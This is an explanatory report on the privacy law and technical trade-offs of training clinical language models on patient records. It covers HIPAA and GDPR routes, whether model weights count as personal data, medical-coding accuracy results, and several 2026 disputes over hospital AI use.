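# Privacy limits on training language models with patient records, and the use of public datasets instead

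## How language models are trained on clinical records

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Companies train general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on enormous quantities of web pages, books and computer code. A clinical language model is trained at least partly on medical text. Hospitals want such models for work like summarising a patient's stay or assigning billing codes. The best training text for them is in the hospitals' own records, which describe identifiable people. In the United States, these records are protected health information (PHI), meaning health information tied to an identifiable person and held by a "covered entity", such as a hospital or insurer, or by its contractor. Data-protection law there and in Europe limits who may train models on such records, where they may do so, and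 what they may take off-site afterwards.

Many researchers therefore use one of the few collections of de-identified patient records that hospitals have released, most often MIMIC, which comes from a single Boston hospital. They assume that the resulting model will work elsewhere. How much privacy or accuracy a hospital loses by training on its own records or on a released dataset depends on what the records contain and how training uses them.

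### What a record contains

One part of an electronic health record is the coded record, a database of diagnosis codes, laboratory values, drugs and times. The rest is clinical notes, the free text that staff write about a patient. Both accumulate quickly. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) lists the data taken from the records of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, a nurse entered age, sex, chief complaint, vital signs, an urgency number and a short note. By the end of the emergency visit, a physician had added the history of the illness, the examination and the reasoning behind decisions, and the record also held imaging reports and laboratory results. The admitting team then wrote its own history, examination and plan. After admission, staff write a progress note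 for each day on the ward and a discharge summary of the whole stay.

Very little of the text in clinical records reads like a journal article. Staff write in shorthand that depends on context. For example, "PE" may mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination. The training data for general models includes some of this shorthand, and *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) looked for its source by searching open training corpora for passages where an abbreviation and its expansion occur together. Software writes much of the remaining text in clinical records. The hospital template reproduced in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* inserts its headings automatically, including "interval history", "allergies" and "code status".

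Clinical notes also contain copied text. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive-care unit, using software logs that record where every character came from. In notes by residents (doctors in specialist training), 50% of the text was copied from elsewhere in the chart, 34% came from templates, and the author had typed or dictated 16%. The copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer then checked the copied text in 173 of the notes against drug charts, radiology reports and other primary data, and found at least one error in 149 of them. One note repeated the phrase "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours.

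Because progress notes repeat earlier text, a million words of them contain far fewer than a million words of independent text, and some of the repeated statements are out of date. Training on notes still adds something that web text lacks. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared the word probabilities of a clinically trained model with those of the general model it was built from. Clinical training had raised the probability of decision headings, hedges and the verbs of clinical reporting, but had barely changed the probability of diagnoses and anatomical terms. This suggests that the general model already had most of the medical vocabulary but lacked the conventions of clinical notes. The comparison covers one older model writing postoperative plans, so it is only a hint about clinical training in general.

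### Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. At each training step, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares the model's predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an existing general model, using a large body of text from one domain, which doesn't need to be labelled. Ronaghi and colleagues cite Me-LLaMA, whose developers used 129 billion tokens and 160 high-end processors, and point out that developers have to repeat continued pretraining for every new generation of general models. A hospital system can also include its notes from the start of a model's training. *Generalist Foundation Models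 Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models pretrained on 80 billion tokens from the records of NYU Langone Health in New York, mixed with 627 billion from the internet.

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of a particular task, each pairing an input with the correct output. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) paired discharge summaries with their correct medical codes. The weights were adjusted only for errors in the predicted codes, not for errors in predicting the summary's text. Thousands of examples can be enough for fine-tuning, while continued pretraining takes billions of tokens.

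Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes either kind of training cheaper. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W$ as it is and trains a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The developer chooses the rank $r$ and the scaling factor $\alpha$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 524,000, or about 3% as many, and training changes only those. The correction can then act along at most 64 independent directions, which is usually plenty for a single task. The hospital ends up with a small file that anyone with the original model can add to it. That file is derived from patient records and may contain information from them despite its small size.

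When a user places a record in a prompt, the model computes its answer from the record and the instructions without changing its weights, so nothing from the record stays in the model afterwards. The same holds for few-shot prompting, where the user adds several worked examples to the request. Privacy then depends on the computer that runs the model. Users normally reach commercial models through a cloud service, which, as *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) notes, raises compliance problems that a locally run open model avoids. Locally run models can be accurate enough. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models that fit within 160 gigabytes of processor memory on 1,664 questions about 183 patients' records. A 70-billion-parameter model answered 94.8% correctly, and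 a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family answered 50.4% correctly.

### A hospital that wants its discharge summaries coded

A hospital might use a language model to assign diagnosis codes to its discharge summaries. American hospitals use ICD-10-CM, a catalogue of more than 70,000 codes, and their reimbursement depends on the codes they assign. A human coder looks up each condition in an index, checks the code in a second list, applies the rules of the relevant chapter, and leaves out conditions that did not affect the patient's care. Most codes are rarely used, while a few are very common.

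Suppose the hospital tests a model on ten summaries, four of which should have the code for heart failure. The model gives those four scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives the other six 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the hospital accepts the code wherever the score exceeds 0.5, it accepts the code for five summaries, three of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of accepted codes that are right: 3/5, or 0.60.
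- Recall is the share of correct codes that the model found: 3/4, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.
- AUROC ignores the cut-off and looks at ranking. Four summaries with the code and six without make 24 pairs, and in 20 of them the summary with the code has the higher score: 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

A model can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If a code belongs on one summary in a thousand, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about ten false alarms for each true case, and its AUROC may still be 0.99.

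With thousands of codes, the F1 score also depends on how it is averaged. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all codes, so common codes dominate it, whereas macro-F1 averages the codes' separate scores, so rare codes count as much as common ones. Wang and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on MIMIC summaries. This strong conventional classifier, which scores every code in a fixed list, had a micro-F1 of 0.596 and a macro-F1 of 0.237.

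A hospital can train a language model on clinical records in several ways. It can use its own notes unaltered, including names, on machines inside the hospital. This loses no information, but the model may retain some of the text, and the hospital may then be unable to share it. The hospital can de-identify the notes first, removing or replacing identifiers until the text meets a legal standard, though re-identification remains possible. It can train with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output of the training procedure, but reduces accuracy somewhat. Or it can train on a substitute dataset such as MIMIC instead of its own notes, but the model will then reflect another hospital's practices.

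Synthetic notes are another possible substitute for patient records. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic notes and raised its F1 on procedure codes from 0.193 to 0.736. The test notes were also synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle real charts full of shorthand and outdated copied text. Some of the information a coder needs isn't in patient records at all. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) trained models on medical classification data and reports that most of them gained about 40 percentage points in coding German tumour diagnoses. Including five worked examples in the prompt changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +4.3 points.

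### Whether local text is worth the trouble

The advice to train locally predates today's large models. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) introduced a model trained on MIMIC's intensive-care notes and recommended that hospitals retrain it on their own notes, because these vary between institutions and settings.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to list a patient's diagnoses from the history of the present illness and laboratory results. They used the records of 13,000 patients admitted through the emergency department of the Yale New Haven Health System, training on 10,000 with LoRA and keeping the rest for validation and testing. Fine-tuning raised top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first-listed diagnosis, from 48.6% to 54.8%. The gain was larger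 in cardiology (11.0 points) and nephrology (12.6 points). It fell to 2.4 points when any of the first three diagnoses could count, so the model probably learned, in part, to better order diagnoses it was already producing. The records still had their identifiers, and the fine-tuned model could reproduce some of them.

Physicians at Beth Israel got strong diagnostic results from raw chart text using a model far larger than Yale's that the hospital's staff had not tuned. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1, a general model that OpenAI released in December 2024, the records of 79 randomly chosen emergency patients as they stood at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission. Two attending physicians made diagnoses from the same information, and two others graded all the lists of diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, o1's list contained the exact or a very close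 diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. On admission, the figures were 79.7%, 75.9% and 68.4%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that *Science* published a slightly revised version of the study in spring 2026, with 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. These percentages are not directly comparable with Yale's, because o1 could offer five diagnoses and the graders accepted near misses.

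Differences in the size and age of the models explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues worked with small models, for which fine-tuning was close to indispensable. On the 50 most common codes in MIMIC, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's micro-F1 from 0.182 with the best prompt to 0.726, partly because the model stopped producing malformed answers. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical models performed worse than their general counterparts, and attributed this to outdated base models and training data drawn mainly from journals. Ronaghi and colleagues found the same with an older model trained on clinical notes. On a test of whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.539, while a newer and larger general model reached 0.858. Using the clinical model to adjust the general model's word choices raised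 that score to 0.886, so the clinical training was still useful.

The task matters too. Jiang and colleagues tested models on hospital operations, including readmission, insurance denials and the coding of patients' other conditions. A model is unlikely to learn from the web which claims an insurer will refuse. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs between 0.366 and 0.717. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with a billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

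In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared PLM-ICD, a medical coding model trained on MIMIC, with general models that had no such training but could consult the official coding materials. They tested the models on 150 MIMIC summaries and split the results by how often each code had appeared in PLM-ICD's training data.

| System | Rare codes (F1) | Uncommon codes (F1) | Common codes (F1) |
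|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained on MIMIC | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a fixed lookup procedure | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 choosing its own lookups | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without lookups | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |

For rare codes, using the reference books worked better than training on tens of thousands of past summaries. The fixed procedure did poorly on injuries and their external causes, where the rules require several linked codes. It scored below 0.03 in every frequency band, while PLM-ICD scored between 0.256 and 0.435. PLM-ICD also had a modest lead on common codes, but it was trained and tested on summaries from the same hospital. It would lose that advantage anywhere else.

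## What United States law allows a hospital to do with its records

The main American rules on hospital records are in the Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under section 164.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a hospital may not use protected health information (PHI) or disclose it outside the hospital unless the rule permits or requires it. The permissions don't mention language models. To train one, a hospital must show that the training is part of a permitted activity, such as billing or research, get its patients' written permission, or remove enough identifiers from the records that the rule no longer applies.

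HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026. *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices' records access requirements* (ADA News, 2026) reports that the changes appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, online fee schedules and sharing with social services. None of these changes concerns model training, but the amendments do concern care coordination, which is part of the definition of health care operations. A hospital that relies on that definition should check whether its wording has changed since the summer.

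### The hospital's own operations

A hospital may use PHI for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without its patients' permission. The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes billing under payment, and quality improvement, auditing, business planning and the creation of de-identified data under operations. Neither definition mentions building software. A model that codes the hospital's own bills or flags patients likely to be readmitted fits the definitions fairly well because it serves a listed purpose, but a general clinical model with no specific purpose is harder to fit.

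Quality studies count as operations only if their primary purpose is not to obtain "generalizable knowledge". Otherwise they are research, which has its own conditions. The same training run could therefore count as operations if a hospital wants a working tool, or as research if it wants to publish a new method. A hospital that wants both has to decide which purpose is primary.

A hospital can have its own staff or a contractor train the model. Passing PHI to another hospital for that hospital's operations is much harder. Both hospitals must have, or have had, a relationship with the patient, the records must concern that relationship, and the purpose must be quality improvement, reviewing or training staff, or detecting fraud. Hospitals in a formal joint arrangement can share more freely, but these conditions prevent most others from pooling records to train a model.

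Even for its own operations, a hospital must limit PHI to the minimum its purpose requires. Under the eCFR's *§ 164.514 Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures*, it may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. A coding model needs discharge summaries and their codes, but continued pretraining on every note in the archive is harder to defend because developers usually want all the text they can get and can't say in advance which notes will help. On 4 August 2026, a Senate committee approved a version of the Health Information Privacy Reform Act that would require HHS to write regulations on how this minimum-necessary standard applies to AI training data, according to Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*.

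### Patient authorisation and research waivers

With a patient's signed authorisation, a hospital can use or disclose PHI for any purpose the form describes, including training a commercial model. The form must identify the information, the people who will disclose and receive it, the purpose, and an expiry date, which for research can be "none". If the hospital is selling the PHI, the form must also state that it is being paid. The minimum-necessary standard doesn't apply, and the hospital generally can't require a signature as a condition of treatment.

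Patients can revoke an authorisation in writing, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted on it. A hospital could argue that finishing training counts as acting on the authorisation. It is less clear whether the exception also covers continued use of the weights. Collecting the signatures is the bigger difficulty. Many former patients have moved or died, and those who sign may differ medically from those who don't.

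Researchers don't need patients' signed authorization if an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, or a similar privacy board waives it. Under the eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures*, the board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without PHI. To show minimal risk, the researchers need at least a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances that the PHI will not be reused, with a few exceptions.

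The researchers can be from outside the hospital and have commercial funding. They don't need the contract that a vendor needs because, according to HHS's *Business Associates*, they aren't performing a regulated function for the hospital. The hospital may charge them a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data, but charging more is a sale of PHI, which requires each patient's authorisation.

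A waiver is an awkward fit for model training because researchers can delete their files on schedule and still have a model that has memorised some of the names in them. A board that approves the training hasn't necessarily approved releasing the weights, so researchers who hope to publish a model should say so in their application.

Some preparatory and historical work doesn't need a board's approval. A researcher may look through protected health information (PHI) to plan a study if none of it leaves the hospital. A researcher may also study the records of dead patients after assuring the hospital that the work concerns only those patients and needs their PHI. The HIPAA Privacy Rule otherwise protects a patient's records for 50 years after death.

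### Limited data sets and de-identified records

A hospital can also remove the most direct identifiers and share the rest as a "limited data set" for research, public health or operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that sets out the permitted uses and users, requires safeguards, and forbids identifying or contacting the patients. The Privacy Rule doesn't require a board's approval or the patients' permission for this kind of sharing. But the data are still PHI, and the recipient can train only the models that the agreement allows.

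The HIPAA Privacy Rule does not cover de-identified data. One way to de-identify records is Safe Harbor, which requires the hospital to remove 18 categories of identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| Information in the record | Limited data set | Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Remove | Remove |
| Telephone and fax numbers, email addresses | Remove | Remove |
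| Social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers | Remove | Remove |
| Vehicle and device identifiers, web and IP addresses | Remove | Remove |
| Fingerprints, voice prints and similar biometrics; full-face photographs | Remove | Remove |
| Dates of birth, admission, discharge and death | May keep | Keep only the year |
| Ages over 89 | May keep | Group as 90 or older |
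| Places smaller than a state | May keep town and full postcode | Keep at most the first three digits of the postcode, if more than 20,000 people live in that area |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | May keep | Remove |

The catch-all in the last row is the hardest to meet with clinical notes. A note may mention that the patient is the town's only vet, or describe an accident that was on the news. Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, so a hospital that recognises a patient from the story hasn't met the standard, even if it has deleted every name and number.

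The alternative is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying anyone is "very small", which the regulation doesn't define numerically, and document the analysis. The expert may leave in details such as exact dates if the risk remains low enough. According to a summary of HHS guidance published on Mondaq, a legal-news site, the expert needs no particular degree, and many experts put a time limit on their conclusions because technology and the available outside data change. Since the conclusion depends on who will receive the data, an analysis for one university under contract doesn't justify putting the same notes on the internet.

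Once records meet either standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts them. A hospital or its contractor may use them for any purpose, subject to other laws (HHS, *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*). A company can buy de-identified notes, train a model on them and sell the model without any patient's permission. The hospital may attach codes that let it re-identify the records later, but it can't derive the codes from patient information, such as the medical record number, or disclose how to reverse them. If it re-identifies a record, the rule applies to that record again.

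Both standards allow some risk of re-identification. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, estimated that risk at up to 0.34% for notes scrubbed by standard software. Whether an expert could call that "very small" is a matter of judgement.

### What a vendor may do with a client's records

Most hospitals buy their software. A company that handles PHI for a hospital is its "business associate", and the two need a written contract that sets out what the company may do with the records. With a few exceptions, the contract can't allow anything the rule forbids the hospital to do. A vendor can therefore train a coding model on a client's summaries for that client's use, if the contract permits it.

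A contract can also allow "data aggregation", in which the vendor combines several clients' PHI for analyses that relate to those clients' operations. A shared coding model for those hospitals arguably qualifies, but a product for new customers is much more doubtful, because the hospitals that supplied the records don't need it for their own operations.

Vendors often want to use patient records to improve their own products. HHS guidance rules out disclosing PHI for a vendor's "independent use or purposes", except as needed for its "proper management and administration". Morgan Lewis (2014), a law firm, pointed out that the rule doesn't expressly define either term and that HHS had offered surprisingly little guidance. Even so, a vendor would have a weak case for treating software improvement as part of managing the company. If product development counted as administration, almost anything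 a company does for profit would too, and the ban on independent use would forbid little.

De-identifying the records first is safer for the vendor, but the vendor also needs the hospital's permission to do that, because HHS considers de-identification a use of PHI. A single clause in the contract is enough to let the vendor build a de-identified dataset, train commercial models on it and keep it after the contract ends. Without that clause, the vendor's subcontractors can't de-identify the records either, according to the HHS commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. For example, a coding company that lacks this permission can't give it to the cloud AI provider it sends notes to.

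A disclosure of PHI counts as a sale if the hospital "directly or indirectly" receives payment for it from the recipient, with exceptions for treatment, research where the payment only covers the cost of providing the data, and some other purposes. A hospital may therefore be selling PHI if it gets cheaper software in return for letting a vendor train the vendor's own product on identifiable notes, but de-identified notes don't raise this problem.

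When the contract ends, the vendor must, if feasible, return or destroy all the PHI it still holds "in any form". Otherwise, the contract's protections continue, and the vendor may use the PHI only for the purposes that prevent its return or destruction. A vendor that has trained a model on the records therefore has to determine whether the model itself is PHI.

### Whether weights trained on PHI are themselves PHI

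Sections 164.501 to 164.514 define de-identified information as health information that doesn't identify anyone and that gives "no reasonable basis to believe" it could be used to do so. They don't mention model weights, and people can reasonably disagree about how the definition applies to several billion numbers.

One argument for treating weights as PHI is based on the wording of the de-identification standard. A hospital may determine that health information isn't identifiable "only if" it uses Safe Harbor or expert determination, and training a model is neither. There is also experimental evidence that the Yale model, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on identifiable records, could reproduce some of the identifiers. If someone can extract a patient's name and diagnosis from a file, it makes little practical difference whether the file stores them as weights or text. The duty to destroy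 PHI "in any form" also supports treating weights as PHI.

The opposing argument is that weights aren't health information about any particular person. Each weight reflects a huge number of passages, much as an average reflects everyone in a sample, and nobody can open the file and look up a patient. Most patients' details may be impossible to extract from the weights. When extraction does work, the attacker may need to know part of the record already, and success under those conditions doesn't necessarily create a reasonable basis to believe that a real recipient could identify someone.

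The average is a poor comparison for a model that repeats names, but the opposing argument is stronger for a model that doesn't. The answer therefore probably depends on the model, its training data and who will have access to it. Expert determination can consider all of these, but Safe Harbor can't easily do so because nobody can confirm by inspecting a weight matrix that it contains no telephone numbers. Training on de-identified notes avoids most of the difficulty because the developers never put PHI into the model.

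If weights are PHI, the hospital can still use the model for its own permitted purposes. Posting the weights online would disclose PHI to everyone who downloads them, and selling them would require authorisation from every patient whose PHI they contain. Selling access to the model while keeping the weights private would still carry some risk, because any output containing a patient's details would also be a disclosure.

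### The coding model under each route

The hospital in the earlier example, which wants to assign diagnosis codes to its discharge summaries, can train the same model under any of the permissions, but its rights over the trained model will depend on which permission it uses.

| Basis for training | What the hospital needs first | Who may train | What may happen to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and operations | A justification for the summaries and codes it uses | Its staff, or a vendor under contract | Internal use; release or sale only if the weights aren't PHI |
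| Authorisation | A signed form from each patient | Anyone the forms cover | Whatever the forms allow |
| Research waiver | Approval from a review or privacy board | The approved researchers | Publication of results; release of weights only if they aren't PHI and the approval allows it |
| Limited data set | Removal of direct identifiers and a use agreement | The users in the agreement | Whatever the agreement allows; release or sale only if the weights aren't PHI |
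| De-identified data | Safe Harbor or expert determination | Anyone | Release or sale, subject to contracts and other law |

For a hospital that only wants to code its own bills, operations is the obvious choice. It requires no patient signatures or board approval, and the model can learn from the summaries as staff wrote them. If another hospital later asks for a copy of the model, the first hospital would need an expert to assess the weights, or would have to train a new model on de-identified summaries. Coding depends mainly on diagnoses, procedures and the course of the illness, so removing names and exact dates would probably reduce this model's accuracy only slightly. A hospital that expects to share its model should de-identify the summaries before training.

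### Records with stricter rules

A hospital needs the patient's authorisation for almost every use of psychotherapy notes. The exceptions include treatment by the therapist who wrote them and the hospital's programmes for training mental-health staff, which means training people rather than models. Psychotherapy notes are only a mental-health professional's notes on counselling conversations, kept separately from the rest of the record, and they exclude prescriptions, test results and summaries of diagnosis or progress. A psychiatric discharge summary in the ordinary chart is normal PHI, even if its contents are sensitive.

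Separate federal regulations, 42 CFR Part 2, protect the records of federally assisted programmes that treat substance-use disorders. These programmes generally need a patient's written consent to disclose records, even for payment or operations, although 2024 amendments let one consent cover all such future disclosures. A hospital with such a programme should exclude the programme's records from the training data or confirm that patients' consents cover this use.

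HIPAA doesn't displace stricter state laws, so data that are free of conditions under HIPAA may still have conditions under state law. If either party lives or does business in California, for example, a contract to sell or license de-identified patient information must prohibit re-identification. The buyer may pass the data on only to recipients who accept the same restrictions.

### Disputes in autumn 2026

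Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported on 29 November that a parent had brought a federal class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The hospital uses software from Abridge that records conversations between clinicians and families and turns them into notes. The parent, whose two children received care there, including mental-health care, alleges that Abridge received the recordings on its own servers and used them to improve its products, that the hospital didn't get proper consent from parents, and that nobody disclosed that the software was on. The parent is seeking damages and a court order to stop the hospital from using the software.

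These are allegations in a pending case. The hospital "strongly" disputes them and describes its technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant. HIPAA doesn't give patients a right to sue, so the claims have to rest on other law. Whether the arrangement complied with HIPAA would depend on what the contract with Abridge permitted and whether the company trained on identifiable recordings or de-identified text. The allegations alone don't establish either. Audio could be harder to de-identify than text, since voice prints are on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers.

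In a notice of 5 November, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York reported that people had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research, without the patients' permission and against its privacy policies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). Weill Cornell learned of this on 6 September and hasn't named the people involved. The data included medical record numbers, dates, providers' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or social security numbers.

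Leaving out the patients' names wasn't enough to de-identify these data, because medical record numbers are also on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. A limited data set can't contain them either. The notice doesn't establish that anyone trained a model on the information, and entering a record into an AI tool doesn't by itself change the model's weights. Sending PHI to an outside company is still a disclosure, whatever the company does with it. Weill Cornell has found no evidence of misuse, has suspended the research, and has requested the deletion of all the data involved. In October, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients to a similar incident, in which a worker had uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

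## What European and British law allows

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, while HIPAA binds only covered entities and their contractors. A technology company that trains a model on identifiable European records must comply with the GDPR even if it has never had a contract with a hospital. The company needs a "lawful basis" under Article 6, which any use of personal data requires, and an exception under Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data.

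### The two conditions for training on health data

Article 6 lists six lawful bases. The three most likely to fit model training are consent, a task in the public interest and the developer's "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh that interest against the patients' interests and rights. Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital would normally rely on its public-interest task.

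Explicit consent is also one of the exceptions in Article 9, but collecting it is as impractical as collecting signed authorisations in the United States. Other exceptions cover health care and its management, public health, and scientific research. These generally depend on a further EU or national law, and each country may add its own conditions for health data. A project that is lawful in one member state may therefore need a different justification in another.

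The hospital that wants its discharge summaries coded would most naturally use the exception for the management of health care. This exception resembles HIPAA's permission for health care operations, and it is just as unclear whether it covers building software. A university that wants to train a clinical model and publish the results would use the research exception.

Under Article 89 of the GDPR, researchers must use no more data than they need, and must use data that don't identify anyone if the work can be done that way. If they meet these conditions, the GDPR treats the research as compatible with the hospital's original purpose for collecting the data. National law may also restrict some of patients' rights, such as the right to object, where exercising them would seriously impair the research. The right to erasure has a similar limit, which matters for model training because a developer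 can't simply delete one patient's contribution from a model's weights.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on research in April 2026. *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that they cover academic, public-sector and commercial research, including research that relies on AI, but not the specific rules for health data. *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research* (apd.cat) reports that the guidelines allow developers to train models without each person's consent if they have another sufficient legal basis. This helps a hospital meet Article 6, but it still needs an Article 9 exception, usually from national law.

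### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

In pseudonymised data, codes replace the identifiers, and someone separately keeps the key needed to reverse the codes. Data are anonymous if nobody can be identified from them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Many records that count as de-identified under HIPAA would only be pseudonymised in Europe, at least when held by the hospital that has the key.

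It was disputed whether pseudonymised data are also personal data for a recipient without the key until the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the commenters beforehand.

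Several of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who regulates the EU's own institutions. He found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. A lower court annulled his decision in 2023. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back.

The judges held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if pseudonymisation really prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty arose when it collected the comments, so the judges assessed it from the SRB's point of view, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data-protection regulation, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR has the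 same definitions.

If a hospital replaces the names in its notes with codes and sends the notes to a university to train a model, the hospital is still handling personal data. It needs a legal basis for sharing the notes and should tell patients who will receive them. Whether the notes are also personal data for the university depends on whether its researchers could realistically identify the patients. A contract that forbids re-identification would help show that they couldn't, but the details in a clinical note can identify a patient even without the key to the codes. The judges also held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, so a doctor's assessment in a note is probably the doctor's personal data too.

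The EDPB has started to turn the ruling into guidance. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the July 2026 draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. This approach resembles expert determination under HIPAA, which also considers the recipient. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the guidelines are still a draft.

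### Whether a trained model is anonymous

The status of model weights is an open question under HIPAA, but European regulators have agreed on a test. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the Irish regulator's request. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports the Board's view that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) adds that regulators should decide case by case.

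Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can ask the developer for documentation of how it chose and cleaned the data, and for the results of attacks on the model such as membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data.

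This test is stricter than the argument that weights are just numbers, but it doesn't count every model trained on patient records as a copy of them. The Yale model that reproduced some of its patients' identifiers would probably fail. A model that can only output medical codes is more likely to pass. Access also matters, because a model that only hospital staff can query gives attackers fewer opportunities than one anybody can download.

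Neither the Board's "insignificant" likelihood nor HIPAA's "very small" risk has a numerical threshold, so two regulators could disagree about the same model. Failing the test has wider consequences in Europe. If the weights contain personal data, every hospital that installs the model is handling the original patients' data and needs its own lawful basis and Article 9 exception. In the United States, HIPAA may not apply to a company that downloads the same weights.

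The Board excluded health data and the other "special categories" in Article 9 from its opinion, so the opinion's discussion of legitimate interests doesn't settle whether a hospital may train on patient records. The anonymity test is still the best guide a hospital has, because it is based on the general definition of personal data.

Regulators have several remedies if a developer trained a model unlawfully. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a post on a privacy-law blog, adds deletion of the model. A hospital that buys a model should check how the vendor trained it, because a breach by the vendor may affect whether the hospital can lawfully use the model.

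If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, later use involves no personal data from training, and A&O Shearman report that the Board would not count the earlier breach against that use. This is slightly odd, because a developer that ignored the law could end up with a usable product if its model leaks nothing, although regulators can still fine the developer for the training.

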